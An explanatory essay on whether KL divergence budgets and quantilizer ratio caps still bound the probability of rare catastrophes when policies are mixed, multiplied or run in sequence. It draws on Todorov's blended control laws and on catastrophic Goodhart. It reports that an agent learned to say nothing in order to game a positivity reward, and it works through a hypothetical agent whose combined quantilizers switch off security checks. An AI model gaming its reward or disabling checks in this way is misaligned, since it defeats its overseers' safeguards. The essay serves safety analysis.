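# Do KL budgets survive when policies are combined?

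## What a divergence budget promises about a single policy

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) budget is an upper limit on how far one probability distribution may diverge from another. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A robot's policy gives probabilities to motor commands, and a language model gives them to the next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers who train language models or program robots use KL budgets when they have a policy they trust, called the base policy π0, and want a better one that still behaves much like it. For a chat assistant, π0 is usually a language model trained only to predict text. Training then pushes a new policy π towards outputs that score well under some reward, while the KL budget keeps π near π0.

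The limit exists because the reward is never quite right. Developers often estimate it from human judgements, and the estimate is most reliable on the kind of output that the base policy already produces. A policy that moves far from the base policy can find outputs that score highly but are worthless or harmful.

Engineers often have several such policies, each within its own budget of the same base. They combine them by picking one at random, multiplying their probabilities, averaging them, or running one after another. Whether the result is still within budget depends on the operation and the kind of budget, so we first need to know what a budget guarantees for a single policy.

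The KL divergence of π from π0 is a sum over all outputs x:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π0(x) )

The KL divergence of a policy π from a base policy π0 is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier π makes each output than π0 does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the base picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, and a new policy picks each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the base is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The divergence of the base from the new policy is about 0.37 nats, so the order matters. The divergence of π from π0 is infinite if π can do something to which π0 gives probability zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, usefully interpret the divergence as the evidence an observer should expect to gather, while π is acting, that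 π and not π0 is acting.

### The policy that a KL penalty selects

In the usual set-up the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0), where r(x) is the reward for output x and β > 0 sets the price of each nat. The best policy has a closed form. Define

g(x) = π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

where Z is the normalizer, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β·ln(g(x)/π0(x)) + β·ln Z. Put that in place of r in the objective and it collapses to

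E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖g)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π = g. So the optimal policy is proportional to π0·exp(r/β), which is the base policy "tilted" by the exponentiated reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

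Under the tilt, two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the base. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with any positive KL penalty kept probability on both regions, as the formula predicts.

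A developer can also set a hard limit, KL(π‖π0) ≤ ε, instead of penalizing divergence. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the bound ε and the penalty constant as two implementations of the same regularization. When the limit binds, the best policy is again a tilt of the base, with β set so that the divergence equals ε.

A KL penalty and a hard KL limit differ in one respect. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the tilted policy never makes an output more than exp(R/β) times likelier than the base policy does, because Z is at least exp(r_min/β). With bounded rewards, a fixed penalty coefficient β therefore caps how much likelier any single output can become, provided that training reaches the optimum. Under a hard limit, β can shrink, and the cap loosens as it does.

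### Per-state budgets, episode budgets and ratio caps

Three quite different conditions go by the name of "staying close to the base".

A per-state budget requires KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) ≤ ε in every state s, however seldom the policy gets there.

An episode budget limits the divergence between whole episodes, the full sequences of actions and observations that π and π0 generate. This divergence is an average over the episodes that π produces.

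A ratio cap requires π(x) ≤ M·π0(x) for every output x. The logarithm of the smallest M that works is the max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order. A ratio cap of M implies a KL of at most ln M, because KL is an average of log-ratios and an average cannot exceed the largest value. A bound on KL does not imply a ratio cap, and most of what follows depends on this.

The chain rule connects the step to the episode. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. Divide the probability under π by the probability under π0, and the environment's factors cancel, which leaves the product of π(aₜ|hₜ)/π0(aₜ|hₜ) over all steps t, where aₜ is the action and hₜ is everything that came before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over π's own episodes gives

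KL(whole episode) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|hₜ) ‖ π0(·|hₜ) ) ]

The simplification of the objective that gave the closed form also carries over to multi-step episodes. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), any policy's penalized value falls short of the best achievable by the penalty's strength times the sum of its per-step divergences from the optimal policy, averaged over its own episodes.

By the chain rule, a per-state budget adds up over the text, so 0.1 nats per token allows up to 25.6 nats over 256 tokens. The chain rule also means that an episode budget does not restrict where in the episode the divergence occurs. With an episode budget of 0.01 nats, a policy can diverge by 10 nats in a state that it reaches once in a thousand episodes, which is enough for it to always take an action that has a base probability of 1 in 22,000 in that state.

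Published definitions fall at different points between these. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) averages the divergence over the states that π visits. Cohen and colleagues total it over all the agent's future actions, then take the worst case over what the agent might observe. Under their definition, a deviation counts fully even in situations that the environment rarely produces, but one that follows a rare action by the policy itself still adds little to the average.

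### Quantilizers

The best-known use of a ratio cap in AI safety is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the idea in a short post, *New paper*, which raises the concern that a system tasked with winning money on the stock market might have no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer picks the highest-scoring action, while a q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy utility (the imperfect score the designers wrote down) and samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's probability.

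Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines a quantilizer for a finite set of actions. The quantilizer starts with the best action and goes down the ranking, giving each action its base probability divided by q until the total reaches one. The action at the boundary gets only the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. With four actions whose base probabilities are 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, best first, and q = 0.1, the best action gets 50%, ten times its base probability. The second would get 100% by the same rule, but only 50% remains, so it gets five times its base probability. No action gets more than 1/q times its base probability, so a quantilizer has a ratio cap of M = 1/q.

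The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be a cost that nobody has written down, and let Q be the quantilizer. Then

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (π0(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q) · Σ π0(x)·c(x)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the base policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The designers only need to know that the cost c is never negative and that its average under the base policy is low.

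Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when this is all anyone knows. For any policy S, let M be the largest value of the ratio S/π0 over all actions. An adversary can put the entire hidden cost on the action with that ratio, scaled so that the base's expected cost is k. The expected cost under S is then exactly M·k, so M is the worst-case cost multiplier. Among policies whose ratio never exceeds M, the one with the most expected proxy utility gives the best actions M times their base probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1/M does. According to a comment in *explained simply quantilizers*, nothing beats quantilization for optimizing reward under a constraint on worst-case expected cost if all you have is a base policy with bounded expected loss.

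Some nearby methods lack the guarantee. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy utility and the base's log-probability tends to settle on one fixed action, whose hidden loss can be unbounded. The KL penalty looks similar, but −KL also contains the entropy of π, which rewards spreading probability across actions, so the penalty's optimum is a tilted distribution rather than a single action.

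Taylor's bound relies on the assumption that c is never negative. Carey calls the gap between the designer's true goal and the proxy the implicit reward, and extends the bound to cases where this reward can be positive but never above some constant. The extended guarantee has an extra loss term, because a quantilizer may drop actions whose hidden benefits the base policy would have delivered. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and if losses are also unlimited, only imitating the base policy exactly gives any guarantee.

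Carey also trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks. On all three, they beat reinforcement learners that optimized the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, at q = 0.01. In Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, there was no clear trend as q changed. The theorem applies only loosely to a trained quantilizer, because it approximates the distribution in the definition and learns from samples of the base policy rather than from the policy itself.

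### What a KL budget allows a rare event

Safety work is usually concerned with the probability of some bad event E that the base policy almost never causes. We compare how a KL budget and a ratio cap constrain this probability, where p is the probability of E under π0 and P is its probability under π.

For the ratio cap the answer is immediate: P ≤ M·p.

For the KL budget, describe each output in two stages, first whether E happens and then which output it is. The chain rule splits the divergence between the two stages, and the second part cannot be negative, so

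ε ≥ KL(π‖π0) ≥ P·ln(P/p) + (1−P)·ln( (1−P)/(1−p) )

The right-hand side equals P·ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. That entropy is at most ln 2. Rearranging,

P ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

A second derivation gives the same bound and shows how tight it is. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) trains controllers against a simulator whose physics may be wrong by up to ε nats, and computes the lowest expected value over all such errors with a standard dual formula in one free parameter η. If we set the value to −1 when E happens and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ceiling on P as the minimum over η of [ln(1 + p(e^η − 1)) + ε]/η. Choosing η = ln(1/p) gives the bound above once ln(2−p) is replaced by ln 2, and the minimizing η gives the exact ceiling.

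A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio cap of 10, so its KL from the base is at most ln 10, about 2.3 nats. The KL equals ln 10 when the cutoff falls exactly between two actions, and it is about 1.96 nats in the four-action example. Suppose one engineer uses the quantilizer and another only requires a KL of at most 2.3 nats.

| Base probability of E | 0.1-quantilizer, at most | KL budget of 2.3 nats, exact ceiling | (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p) |
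|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in 100 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 22% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% | 14% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% | 11% |

For the one-in-a-million event E, the KL budget alone allows a policy to raise the probability to about 1 in 5. A policy can reach this ceiling by acting like the base four times in five and causing E otherwise. The branch that causes E has a log-ratio of about 12 nats, but it has a weight of only a fifth in the KL average. Lowering the base probability p from a millionth to a trillionth cuts the ceiling only by about half, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of p.

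For a KL budget to match the quantilizer's guarantee for that event, the engineer would have to set ε to about 0.000014 nats, which would make π the same as the base policy for nearly all purposes. A budget of ln(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, allows π to make E certain.

The 1 in 5 is a ceiling, and a policy reaches it only if the reward favours E. With a reward of 1 for E and 0 otherwise, the tilted policy reaches it exactly. A reward that is indifferent to E leaves its probability roughly unchanged. The ceiling is still the relevant number, because the guarantee has to cover a reward whose errors nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that under KL regularization very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base "remain very unlikely". That is right for impossible outcomes, which stay impossible, and for budgets that are small next to ln(1/p),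 but it overstates the protection for budgets of several nats.

### Two results from 2024

Kwa and colleagues considered a proxy reward equal to the true utility plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. They proved that for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with average proxy reward above M and a KL from the base below ε. That policy's true utility may be no better than the base's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

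The construction again uses the rare-event policy, which raises the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by about c, and the KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t)·ln( (c/t) / (base probability of exceeding t) ).

Suppose the base exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the policy aims for outcomes above t with probability c/t, where c = 10. At t = 1,000, that probability is 1% and the KL divergence from the base is about 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the probability is 0.01% and the divergence is about 0.0024 nats, for the same gain. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 nats at both thresholds, so raising t doesn't help. Heavy tails also break the closed-form optimum, because the normalizer Z is then infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

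A modest ratio cap would rule the construction out. At t = 1,000 it multiplies the probability of the extreme outcome by ten million.

Kwa and colleagues extended the theorem to language models, where each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. They also proved that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is reduced. To see which case holds in practice, they sampled rewards from two open reward models and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial inputs with extreme scores. A policy that, 1% of the time, used the best input they found would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

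They caution that finding light tails in two reward models does not show that later ones will have them, and that their search could not cover the space of texts. The positive result also requires independence, which seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, yet strong optimization leaves utility at its starting point. They conclude that the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on a reward learned from people's judgements) with faulty rewards cannot depend on the KL term alone. A bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the catastrophic case, though bounding the reward can introduce errors of its own.

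Cohen and colleagues found a different weakness, which lies in the base policy. Developers rarely have the trusted policy itself, only a model that imitates it. A policy with a small KL from the imitator can still have a large KL from the trusted policy, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In their proof, the trusted policy never takes some action, while the imitator and the new policy both take it with a small probability. The trusted policy and the new one are then both within ε of the imitator, but the KL of the new policy from the trusted one is infinite.

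Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that does Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximal reward. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the imitator must give the switched behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. Δ is small for a simple event and a simple reward, so near-optimal reward-seeking lies within a small KL of the imitator, whatever the real demonstrator would have done. A quantilizer with a ratio cap of 2^Δ would allow the same policy, so it gives no more protection here than a KL budget, because both are defined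 relative to the same flawed base.

They tried a version of this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model, as the base model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost no divergence, so nearly all the divergence fell in the first few turns. The 10-nat agent learned this only partly. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% with the 10-nat agent.

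A policy within 10 nats of the base can always do something that the base does only once in e^10, or about 22,000, tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 shows a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from the real data than from the base model of that data. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. They advise developers to track the total KL rather than the KL per token, which is an application of the chain rule. The experiment did not test whether near-optimal policies are simple, and the theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build.

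Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, any KL budget that holds relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator.

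Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers no longer always include an explicit KL term, and that policies usually stay close to their starting point anyway, because training begins there and seldom runs to convergence. Without an explicit term, nobody has chosen ε, and the rare-event ceiling depends on whatever divergence training happened to produce. In their 100-action toy problem, they also tried self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The policy collapsed onto one of the two rewarded regions at every strength of KL penalty they tried. This small example is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion that a KL term does not repair a skewed training signal.

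### Ways of putting policies together

The simplest way to combine two policies π1 and π2, each within some KL budget of π0, is a mixture, which picks one at random with fixed weights and follows it. Control theorists blend control laws in a related way, with weights that vary by state. Two quantilizers with the same base are a special case because each has a cap on its probability ratio to the base as well as a KL limit.

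Language-model developers often add log-probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. The full product is proportional to π1·π2/π0 and applies both policies' changes to the base at full strength. The geometric average is proportional to π1^w·π2^(1−w), with w between 0 and 1, and applies them at partial strength. Roboticists who average two skills' Q-functions (estimates of the future reward from each action) also get a geometric average if each skill is a tilt of the same base. Consensus sampling and some methods for preventing copying rely on outputs that are reasonably likely under each of several models. A system can also run bounded policies one after another over many steps, in which case their ratio caps multiply.

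Multiplying or intersecting probabilities leaves weights that do not sum to one, and the usual fix is to divide them by their total, Z. When the component policies put little probability on the same outputs, Z is small, and dividing by it can raise an output's probability far above what any of them gave it.

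## Todorov's blended control laws: choosing between policies at random

In 2009 Emanuel Todorov showed in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* that, for a class of control problems, the optimal policy for a blended goal is exactly a mixture of the optimal policies for the separate goals. The penalty in these problems is a KL divergence from a fixed base, so we can also use the theorem to see what happens to a KL budget when policies are mixed.

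### Control as a change to a random process

Start with a system that nobody is controlling, such as a hand that drifts or a marker that wanders around a grid. Its passive dynamics p(x′|x) give the probability that it moves from state x to state x′ when left alone. A controller replaces p with transition probabilities u(x′|x) of its own, but it cannot make a move that has probability zero under p. Each step costs

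q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

where q(x) ≥ 0 is the cost of being in state x. The passive dynamics are the base policy π0 here, and every nat of divergence costs one unit.

Todorov introduced these problems in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) and gave the KL term an economic interpretation. Before each move, the controller sets a price of ln(u/p) for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects that amount if the price is negative. The KL divergence is the expected payment, so a KL budget limits the average payment, while a ratio cap limits the largest one.

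Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives an example with a fair coin, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The controller can bias the coin. Forcing tails every time would have a KL cost of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The best bias gives heads a probability of 27%, for a total cost of about 0.38. Of that, 0.27 is the expected cost of heads and 0.11 is the KL.

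For problems with many steps, let v(x) be the optimal cost-to-go, which is the expected total cost from state x onwards under the best control. It satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ) + E[v(x′)] }

where the average E is over next states drawn from u. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Write G[z](x) for the average of z(x′) under the passive dynamics. The minimization is the KL-penalty problem from the previous section, with −v(x′) as the reward and a price of 1 per nat, so the best law is a tilt of the passive dynamics:

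u(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / G[z](x)

The minimum itself is −ln G[z](x). Putting that into the equation for v and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · G[z](x)

This equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution. The usual equation for v has a minimum in it and lacks this property.

In a familiar special case, the KL cost is the quadratic energy cost that control engineers already use. When a motor command u pushes a system with Gaussian noise of size σ, the KL over a short interval h is h‖u‖²/2σ².

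### Blending the final costs

Now take several tasks that share the same passive dynamics, the same state costs q and the same set of final states. They differ only in the final cost f_k(x), which is what the system pays for ending in state x. An engineer has already solved each task, so the desirability z_k and the control law u_k are known. The blended task has the final cost

f(x) = −ln Σ w_k · exp(−f_k(x))

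for some positive weights w_k. This is a soft minimum, meaning that it is low wherever at least one of the f_k is low. With two targets, the blended task is to reach one or the other. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe this as doing X or Y, in contrast to the X and Y that roboticists want when they average Q-functions.

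At a final state z = exp(−f), so the blended desirability there is Σ w_k·z_k. Because the equation for z is linear, the same sum solves it at every other state too. Put the sum into the formula for the optimal law:

u(x′|x) = Σ w_k · p(x′|x) · z_k(x′) / Σ w_s · G[z_s](x)

Multiply and divide each term in the numerator by G[z_k](x), and it turns into the component law u_k times a weight. Since G[z_k](x) = exp(q(x))·z_k(x), and the factor exp(q(x)) is the same for every component, it cancels. This leaves

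u(x′|x) = Σ m_k(x) · u_k(x′|x), with m_k(x) = w_k·z_k(x) / Σ w_s·z_s(x)

The weights m_k(x) are positive and sum to one, so the blended law is a mixture at every state, with weights that depend on the state. For example, if the w_k are equal and the remaining cost from the current state is 2 for the first target and 5 for the second, the first law gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 95%.

Todorov applied this to a model of a two-jointed arm with around 20 million discrete states. He mixed the optimal laws for two targets that were far apart and had steep final costs. The combined controller took the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course. If the targets were closer or the costs shallower, the same formula would produce a controller that interpolates between them.

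### Why a mixture stays within budget

Any mixture has a KL budget no worse than its components, whether or not the components are optimal for anything. Let π = Σ w_k·π_k. For each component, split the log-ratio in two:

ln(π/π0) = ln(π_k/π0) − ln(π_k/π)

Average both sides over outputs drawn from π_k, multiply by w_k and add up over k. On the left, averaging over the components is the same as averaging over π, so

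KL(π‖π0) = Σ w_k·KL(π_k‖π0) − Σ w_k·KL(π_k‖π)

The subtracted term is never negative, so the mixture's KL is at most the weighted average of the components' KLs. This property is called convexity. If every component is within ε, the mixture is too. The subtracted term is zero when the components are identical and grows as they differ more. For two components chosen with equal probability, it is at most ln 2, because π is at least half of each component.

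Ratio caps survive for a simpler reason. The ratio π(x)/π0(x) is a weighted average of the ratios π_k(x)/π0(x), so if each of those is at most M, π(x)/π0(x) is also at most M.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a mixture can be within budget while one of its components is far outside it. For example, the rare-event policy from the previous section is within 2.3 nats of the base, but one of its two components always causes the event and is 13.8 nats away.

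The theorem about Todorov's problems also extends beyond KL. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the framework to Rényi divergences, which include the logarithm of the ratio cap.

### From one step to the whole path

Convexity applies at each state whatever the weights are, so if every component stays within a per-state budget in every state, the blended law does too. Convexity at each state is not enough to guarantee an episode budget, because the blended law reweights its components at every step, and an episode could begin under one law and end under another.

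In Todorov's problems this turns out not to matter. The argument needs a formula from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* for the probability of a whole path x₀, x₁, …, x_T under an optimal law. Each step has the probability exp(−q(x))·p(x′|x)·z(x′)/z(x). When we multiply the steps together, every intermediate z appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels. For component k this gives

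P_k(path) = [ z_k(x_T) / z_k(x₀) ] · W(path)

where W(path) is the product of exp(−q(xₜ))·p(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) over the steps. W is the same for every component, because the tasks share p and q. The blended law has the same formula with z = Σ w_k·z_k, so

P(path) = Σ w_k·z_k(x_T)·W(path) / Σ w_s·z_s(x₀) = Σ m_k(x₀) · P_k(path)

The blended law therefore gives the same distribution over paths as picking component k with probability m_k(x₀) at the start and following it to the end. The inequality from the last subsection now applies to whole paths. By the chain rule, which *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) also derives for Gaussian trajectories, the expected total control cost along a path equals the KL between the controlled and passive path distributions. If every component is within ε of the passive dynamics over an episode from x₀, then so is the blend. A ratio cap on whole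 paths also carries over to the blend.

This is consistent with a controller that decides online. Suppose someone picked a component at the start and did not tell us which. After watching the system reach x, we could use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that they picked component k. This probability is proportional to m_k(x₀)·z_k(x)/z_k(x₀), and hence to w_k·z_k(x), so it equals m_k(x). The blended law therefore weights each component's control by the probability that this component brought the system to its current state.

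### Two rooms

Bayes' rule is essential here, as an example of switching between components without it shows. An episode has two steps. In the first, the policy enters room A or room B. In the second, it either acts normally or causes a disaster. The base policy picks each room half the time, and in either room it causes a disaster once in a million.

Policy π1 always enters A and acts there exactly as the base does, but it would always cause a disaster in B, which it never enters. Policy π2 is the same with A and B swapped.

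Each policy's KL from the base over its own episodes is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all from the choice of room. Each also has a ratio cap of 2 on whole episodes. Either policy run on its own would have a disaster once in a million episodes, as the base does.

Suppose the system follows π1 for the first step and π2 for the second. It enters A and then causes a disaster with certainty. The base does this with probability ½ × 10⁻⁶, so the KL is ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5 nats, and the ratio cap rises from 2 to 2,000,000.

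| How the policies are combined | KL from the base over the episode | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| π1 or π2 alone | 0.69 nats | 1 in a million |
| Toss a coin once, follow the chosen policy to the end | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Toss a new coin at each step | 6.2 nats | 1 in 2 |
| π1 for the first step, π2 for the second | 14.5 nats | certain |

Tossing a coin once per episode to choose the policy reproduces the base's behaviour exactly. The two policies never produce the same episode, so the subtracted term in the identity reaches its maximum, ln 2, and cancels the average entirely. Tossing a new coin at each step also picks the rooms evenly, but half the time the policy acting in a room is the one that never goes there.

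The example works because an episode budget doesn't count how a policy behaves in a room that it never enters. A per-state budget would have revealed the problem, because π1's law in room B is 13.8 nats from the base. If every component satisfies a per-state budget ε in every state, then any rule for switching between them, even an adversary's, stays within ε in every state and within T·ε over T steps.

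Checking every state is hard for a trained policy, though, and common training methods don't attempt it. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), for example, uses a trust-region constraint that averages the KL over the states the current policy visits, so states that policy never reaches have no weight.

### One policy with the same visits

A system that chooses its policy by a single coin toss has to store the result. Engineers often want a single memoryless policy, which picks its action from the current state alone. In *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022), a mixture policy samples one component policy and follows it for the whole episode, and its visits to each state and action are the weighted average of the components' visits. A single memoryless policy can reproduce those visits.

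In Wagner and colleagues' formula, the single policy in state s follows each component k with a weight proportional to w_k·d_k(s), where d_k(s) measures how often component k visits s. In the rooms example, the single policy enters each room half the time, then follows π1 in A and π2 in B, so it matches the base exactly. They use this construction in a convergence proof for a reinforcement-learning method meant for tasks where no safety violation is acceptable. The construction suits the proof because the single policy's expected reward and expected cost are also weighted averages of the components'.

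The KL budget survives as well. For a memoryless policy, the KL over an episode is the sum over states of the expected number of visits times the KL in that state. The single policy visits state s Σ w_k·d_k(s) times on average. By convexity, its KL there is at most the average of the components' KLs, weighted by w_k·d_k(s). Adding up over states gives at most Σ w_k·KL_k. (The KL in Wagner and colleagues' own proof runs in the opposite direction, from the current policy to the new one, but they also get their bound from convexity.)

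A ratio cap on whole episodes can fail. Suppose harm requires two unusual actions in a row, the base policy takes each one time in ten, and the state in the second step doesn't record what happened in the first. Policy π1 always takes the unusual action in the first step and copies the base in the second. Policy π2 copies the base in the first step and always takes the unusual action in the second.

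Each component policy causes harm 10% of the time, against 1% for the base, so both have a ratio cap of 10. Tossing a coin once to choose between them also gives 10%. The single policy takes the unusual action 55% of the time at each step, independently, so it causes harm about 30% of the time. Its KL is 1.25 nats, well below the 2.3 nats of either component, but its harm ratio is about 30, three times their cap.

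If the state recorded the first action, the single policy would reproduce the coin-toss mixture exactly, because the weights would then follow Bayes' rule on the full history. Todorov's laws reproduce the mixture without a record of the history because W(path) cancels. In other problems, the engineer has to store the coin's result or include the history in the state.

### Luck that the controller does not choose

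The path formula fixes the starting state x₀, and the weights m_k(x₀) depend on it. This matters if the budget is an average over random starting states. Suppose 1% of episodes begin in state S1 and 1% in S2. From S1, the first law uses 10 nats of control to reach its target, while the second law does nothing because all its outcomes have the same cost, 20. From S2, the roles swap. From any other starting state, neither law does anything. So each law averages 0.1 nats per episode.

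From S1, the remaining cost is 10 under the first law and 20 under the second, so the blended law follows the first with probability 99.995%. From S2, it follows the second law with the same probability. It uses about 10 nats from either state, which averages 0.2 nats per episode, twice the budget of either component. The identity still holds for each starting state, but the weights now depend on which state comes up by chance, and they favour the law that uses its nats there.

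Random events in the middle of an episode can do the same. Todorov's framework mostly rules them out by requiring that the controls and the noise can cause the same transitions. Todorov calls this a significant limitation, since it excludes systems with disturbances that the controls cannot reproduce, such as a gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways when its motors only push up and down.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formulation that covers more systems. The controller chooses a policy over actions and, for planning only, an artificial set of transition probabilities. Each choice has its own KL penalty. When the two penalties have equal weight, the linear equation holds again, so the controller can blend solutions. The drawback is that the controller plans optimistically, as if it could make favourable transitions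 more likely by accepting a penalty.

The blended law is still a mixture at each state in that formulation. Over whole episodes, however, the terms in the path formula cancel only under the artificial transitions, and the real system follows the true ones. If a gust blows the drone to S1 or S2 halfway through the flight, the episode budget doubles, as it does with a random start.

Tossing the coin before anything random happens keeps the average within 0.1 nats here, for any start and any wind, but the choice of target then can't respond to what happens. Half the time, the coin sends the system from S1 toward the target with a remaining cost of 20, whereas the blended law would almost always choose the target with a remaining cost of 10.

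## Two quantilizers that share a base

Todorov's blended laws stay within budget because they are mixtures. Engineers with two quantilizers can also mix them, but they may prefer to multiply them, so that an action must score well on both proxies, or to run one on the output of the other. The three combinations have widely different ratio caps, even for a single decision.

Suppose a coding agent must choose one change to a program. The base policy π0 imitates changes that trusted programmers would write. One 0.1-quantilizer ranks the changes by how many tests pass afterwards, and the other ranks them by how short they are. The catastrophe E is a one-line change that switches off the program's security checks, so nothing is blocked and every test passes. The base policy writes this change with probability one in a million.

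Let A1 and A2 be the sets of changes that the two quantilizers accept. Each set has a base probability of 0.1, assuming the cutoffs fall between changes. Each quantilizer gives the changes in its set ten times their base probability and all other changes zero.

### A random choice between them

If the agent tosses a coin to choose which quantilizer to follow, a change in both sets gets ten times its base probability, and a change in only one set gets five times. The cap is still 10, so the catastrophe has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 200,000 if it is in only one set. The expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base's.

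The drawback is that a low score on one proxy doesn't rule out a change. Half of the agent's changes come from the quantilizer that ignores length, and some of those will be very long.

### Multiplying them

The full product Q1·Q2/π0 equals 100·π0 on the changes that both quantilizers accept and zero elsewhere. The geometric average equals 10·π0 on those changes and zero elsewhere, whatever the positive exponents. After normalization, both operations give the same policy, which is the base restricted to those changes. Averaging is as restrictive as multiplying here because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

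Let s be the base probability of the shared set. Each shared action gets 1/s times its base probability, so the cap is 1/s. This cap depends on how much the proxies agree, which we can't work out from either quantilizer's own cap.

| Combination | Ratio cap | Probability of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One quantilizer, or a random choice | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Product, both accept the same 10% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
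| Product, proxies independent (s = 1%) | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Product, s = 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Product, the catastrophe is all they share | 1,000,000 | certain |
| One after the other | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the row where the catastrophe is certain, each quantilizer is about 2.3 nats from the base and their product is 13.8 nats from it. If the two quantilizers have no actions in common, the normalizer is zero and the product is undefined.

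A computer can run one quantilizer by drawing changes from the base until one passes the proxy, which takes ten draws on average. The chance of drawing a catastrophe is at most the expected number of draws times one in a million. To sample from the product, the computer must keep drawing until one change passes both proxies, which takes 1/s draws on average. In each case, the ratio cap equals the expected number of draws. If only the catastrophe passes both proxies, the computer will draw about a million changes on average before returning the catastrophe.

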